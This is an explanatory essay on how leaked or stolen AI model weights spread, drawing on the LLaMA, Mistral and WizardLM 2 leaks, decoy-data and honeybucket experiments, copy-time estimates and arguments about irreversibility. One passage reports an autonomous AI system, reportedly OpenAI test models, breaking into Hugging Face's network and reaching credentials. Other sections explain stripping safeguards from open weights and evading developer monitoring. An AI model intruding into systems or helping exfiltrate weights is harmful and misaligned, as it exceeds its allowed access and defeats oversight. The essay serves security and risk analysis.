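On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a torrent link to the whole package on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta couldn't stop the spread by shutting down one server. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and Meta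 sent takedown requests.

Outsiders were probably running the leaked models within days, though nobody recorded exactly when the first one did. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from someone who had finished the download and was running the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory. The week after the leak, 4chan members were claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

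In late January 2024 a user posted an unfamiliar model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. Others tested it, and within days someone had converted the compressed model back to full size, according to VentureBeat. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, then confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He suggested that the poster credit Mistral but did not demand the model's removal.

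Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. This was a withdrawn release rather than a theft, and Microsoft's announcement had attracted people who might never have noticed a leaked file.

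No theft of a leading AI company's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission never held its weights. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's network and reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and did not report a theft of weights. OpenAI later said that models it was testing had caused the intrusion, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.

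The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no thefts happened. The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known because someone posted the weights publicly. A theft might never become known if the thief kept the weights private, and companies don't always announce the break-ins they know about.

### What happens to decoy files

No one seems to have published an experiment with leaked decoy weights. Experiments with decoy documents are the nearest substitute, because a stranger can copy a document once and keep it, as with weights.

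In 2015 the security company Bitglass created a spreadsheet of 1,568 invented people, with Social Security and credit card numbers. A hidden watermark sent Bitglass the location and IP address of anyone who opened the file. Bitglass put the spreadsheet on Dropbox and seven criminal sites, according to Dark Reading's *What Happens When Personal Information Hits The Dark Web*. In 12 days the file reached 22 countries and received nearly 1,100 views and 47 downloads.

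Lemos (2015), in *Experiment Tracks Dissemination of Illicit Data on Dark Web*, calls the project "half experiment and half publicity stunt" and mentions only two dark-web sites besides Dropbox. The number of readers is also uncertain because, as Infopackets' *Experiment Tracks Spread of 'Stolen Data' Online* points out, criminals may have disabled the watermark, and Bitglass would have missed any who did. Bitglass also couldn't see what anyone did with the data after opening the file.

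When Bitglass ran a similar experiment in 2021, it recorded over 13,200 views and passed the 2015 total in less than 24 hours, according to Vigilance Security Magazine (2021). Bitglass concluded that stolen data now spreads faster, but it had also changed the bait from a list of people to files presented as containing logins for retailers, government bodies and other organisations. On the hacker forum that Stibbe and colleagues studied, posts advertising more valuable accounts got several times as many views, so the new bait could explain much of the increase.

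Two experiments with Google spreadsheets measured interest in links on paste sites. *Honey Sheets* (Lazarov, Onaolapo and Stringhini, 2016) reports 165 openings in 72 days after the team leaked links to five decoy sheets. It acknowledges that visitors may have made copies to read offline, which the team couldn't track. *Master of Sheets* (Onaolapo, Lazarov and Stringhini) describes a larger experiment in summer 2018, in which the team leaked links to 100 sheets and visitors opened 98 of them within about a month.

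Fewer than 10% of the 98 sheets had been visited within 22 hours of the leak, but 80% had been visited by hour 25, so about 70 sheets got their first visitor in the same three hours. A single program working through a list of links could produce this pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that programs may have opened some of the sheets. If one program did make most of these first visits, the delay of about a day is close to a single observation.

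### Finding a file and taking it

The "honeybucket" studies are more relevant to an AI company, which may well keep its weights in cloud storage. A bucket is a top-level folder in a cloud storage service, and a honeybucket is a decoy bucket that researchers leave open to the public. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues set up 112 honeybuckets on AWS in February 2022 and monitored them for six months.

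Someone listed the files in one bucket within 40 minutes, but nobody downloaded a file from any bucket for 27 days. Among the buckets that had downloads, the first came after 78 days on average. Of the 6,567 internet addresses that contacted the buckets, just over 700 tried to download a file, so programs that check whether a bucket exists are evidently much more common than visitors who want its contents.

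APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) reports that storage buckets named after companies attracted an average of about 195 addresses each. The researchers gave other buckets random names and leaked some of those names on GitHub, Pastebin, Twitter and elsewhere, but these attracted only about 6 addresses each. They conclude that visitors find buckets by guessing their names, not by following links.

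By contrast, strangers try AWS keys within minutes of their appearing on GitHub. Programs that search GitHub for keys may ignore bucket names. A random name also gives no hint that a bucket contains anything valuable. The researchers didn't leak the company names, to avoid harming the companies, so the study can't show how quickly people would follow a public link to a bucket that seemed to belong to a well-known AI company.

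In a second experiment, in October 2022, the team put a document containing a login for a decoy server in each of 120 buckets named after large American companies. In six months, 182 addresses downloaded the document, but only eight visitors, about 4%, tried the login. At least one of the eight may not have been a criminal. That visitor, apparently from a security-testing company, found the bucket, read the document and tried the login within three minutes.

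Owners may not notice such visits. *Stratosphere* (2023) reports 4,769 public cloud storage buckets in which strangers had left messages warning the owner that anyone could write to the bucket. In 46% of cases, the owner seemed not to notice and kept adding files. A stranger who only copied a file would be even harder to notice, unless the owner kept and checked access logs.

### Passwords, API keys and weights compared

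| | Password | API key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders find it | Posted lists, phishing, malware and breaches | Programs search public code for known formats | People share links, or a thief breaks in |
| Whether testing leaves a trace | Yes, in the service's records | Yes, in the provider's records | Not with the owner, once the tester has a copy |
| Whether the owner can revoke it | Yes | Yes | No |
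| What a user needs to profit | A way past login checks and something valuable in the account | Very little, since the owner pays for the computing | Suitable hardware and the money to run it |
| Whether a thief gains by publishing it | Sometimes, in reputation or new customers | Rarely, since the provider may revoke the key | Possibly in reputation, but at the cost of exclusive use |

A program can recognise a leaked key by its format, but someone who finds a link to a large file has to decide whether it is worth downloading. The experiments with passwords on paste sites and forums are therefore a better guide to leaked weights than the experiments with cloud keys. The password experiments suggest that the response depends on how many people see the posting and how valuable it sounds. The LLaMA leak is consistent with this, since a famous company's model spread quickly from a busy forum.

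The methods for measuring attempts mostly fail for weights. A thief has to contact AWS to test a canary key, but someone with a copy of a model can test it on an offline computer. Mistral had watermarked the model that its customer's employee leaked. That kind of watermark could help the company identify whose copy it was, but not who is running it. Researchers could count how many people downloaded decoy weights from a server they controlled, but not how many ran them or passed them on.

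Public download counts are a poor measure of how widely model weights have spread. In 2026, a malware repository on Hugging Face posing as an OpenAI model showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a suspicion that someone had inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy. Counts can also be too low. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) gives 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for 15 new releases, but it counts only the original repositories, not copies that other users uploaded.

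Research on how slowly owners revoke exposed keys does not apply directly to leaked weights, because weights cannot be revoked. Takedown requests can make copies harder to find, but they are unlikely to remove all of them. Suppose 50 people have posted a model and the owner has a 95% chance of getting each copy removed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of removing every copy is about 8% (0.95^50). Even if every posted copy were removed, people who had already downloaded the model could post it again.

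A thief with stolen weights has to pay for computers and electricity, whereas a thief who sells access through a stolen AI key leaves the victim to pay for the computing. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that was not previously available to the public and performs unusually well for its price.

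Evidence that criminals quickly make money from stolen AI keys doesn't apply to stolen model weights. The most likely thieves of weights may have other aims, such as using a model without its owner's supervision or learning how a competitor built it. A company or government with its own data centres could do either without selling anything.

Thieves also have different reasons to publish weights than to publish keys. If someone posts a working API key on GitHub, the provider may disable it and other thieves may use up its limit. Published weights keep working, so a person who wants attention loses little by posting them. But a thief who wants an advantage over others loses it by sharing the file, and also alerts the company. The public leaks of 2023 and 2024 are therefore probably poor evidence of what a spy or a competitor would do.

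### How long copying takes

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, called parameters, which often take up two bytes each. LLaMA's largest model has 65 billion parameters, so at that size the file is about 130 GB, or 1,040 gigabits. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes about 17 minutes.

The largest new model that lvwerra lists for mid-2026 has 952 billion parameters, which would take up about 1.9 terabytes (1,900 GB) at two bytes each. The table gives the copying time at three constant speeds.

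| Size of file | 10 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 GB | 29 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1.9 terabytes | 18 days | 4.2 hours | 25 minutes |

These times help explain why Microsoft's quick withdrawal of WizardLM 2 failed. Even a terabyte takes only a little over two hours to download on a fast connection, and one person with a complete copy can start the spread again.

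Once a thief is inside a company's network, the company's last chance to prevent the theft is while the model weights are being copied out. If the company cuts the connection partway through, the thief is left with an incomplete file, which is probably of little use for running the model. A company that limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would have days to notice someone copying a terabyte. A thief might copy slowly anyway to avoid being noticed.

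Companies don't always notice a break-in within hours. The system that broke into Hugging Face moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. In 60 hours, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 27 terabytes, enough for 14 copies of the 952-billion-parameter model.

### What it takes to run a copy

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer generally needs enough fast memory to hold all the weights. After the LLaMA leak, one user ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, so the full 130 GB of weights wouldn't have fitted. The user probably compressed the model by storing each parameter less precisely (quantisation). At half a byte per parameter, the file shrinks to about 33 GB, but the model's output usually gets somewhat worse.

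Another user, the computer scientist Simon Willison, ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. People with ordinary equipment could therefore use the leaked weights, although not everyone could run the largest model.

Today's largest models need much more hardware. Holding 952 billion parameters in memory would take at least 24 chips with 80 GB each at two bytes per parameter, or six at half a byte. Someone can rent that many chips, but renting costs money and creates a record with the rental company. Few people who found such a file on a forum could run it within a few hours.

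### Would thieves use stolen weights within minutes?

Strangers try some leaked credentials within minutes, and the evidence partly supports expecting people to use publicly posted model weights as quickly. People had copied and re-shared WizardLM 2 within hours and were running LLaMA within days. Use within minutes is also technically possible for a small model, because 7 billion parameters take up about 14 GB, which downloads in under two minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

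But these cases became news because people were interested in the models. Nobody knows how many leaked models attracted no attention, so the cases can't show how quickly a typical one spreads. Reports that give only the fastest attempt to use a decoy key have the same weakness.

The evidence doesn't support the inference for private thefts. Attackers exploited keys quickly when the keys leaked in places that many strangers watch, whereas nobody else sees weights that a thief keeps private. Passwords stolen by malware are a closer comparison. In the Gmail experiment, most visits to those accounts came more than 25 days after the theft.

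Even that comparison may mislead. Malware operators collect passwords in bulk and may take weeks to look at a given one. Someone who breaks into an AI company to steal a model has probably planned what to do with it and may have the hardware ready, so the delay before use could be much shorter. It could also be longer if the thief wanted to study the model first, and the company would have no record of the thief studying or using it.

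Findings about speed do apply to credentials that lead to weights. Suppose an employee of an AI company accidentally publishes a cloud access key on GitHub, and the key opens the storage that holds a model. A stranger tries the key after 8 minutes, the typical delay for keys that strangers tried in the Codatus experiment, and immediately starts copying at 1 gigabit per second. The thief will have finished copying a 130 GB model around minute 25. If the company revokes the key an hour after it was published, a thief copying a one-terabyte model will have only about 39% of it.

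This example is close to a worst case. Most of the strangers who tried Codatus's keys only checked that they worked, and visitors to the honeybuckets took weeks to download anything. But late action, which can still limit the damage from an ordinary leaked key, does not help a company once its weights have been fully copied.

### Can a leak's harm fade?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that models with public weights can spread quickly and irreversibly. They focus mainly on models that companies release on purpose, but their reasoning also applies to leaks. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because the weights of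 that model are public. A company can make a model much harder to get by no longer distributing it, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies they already have.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues explain that filters around a model are trivial to switch off, and that enough further training can undo any model's safety training. People already do this with openly released models. ThreatDown, which sells security software, counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. People would probably remove the safeguards from a leaked model too.

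A developer also can't monitor how people use a stolen copy of its model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently banned accounts for using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and it could detect them partly because it runs the model itself.

One reply is that weights can spread irreversibly without causing lasting harm, because hardware limits who can run a large model and newer models soon replace it. LLaMA's original weights still work, but far better models are now free to download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable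 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the gap stays that small, someone who steals a leading model gets at most about a year's lead over people who wait for a free equivalent.

The reply is convincing about thieves who would use a stolen model for everyday tasks, since free models already do most of what they need. It is weaker about a government or large company, which can afford the hardware and may value a few months' lead. It also depends on companies continuing to release powerful models openly, because stolen weights would stay valuable for longer if they stopped.

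If a model has a dangerous ability that defenders need time to prepare for, a leak could lead to break-ins in the year before a free model matches it. According to Fortune, Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. A thief who copied the weights during that period could have used the model to look for flaws that those companies had not yet fixed, and Anthropic could not have cut off access.
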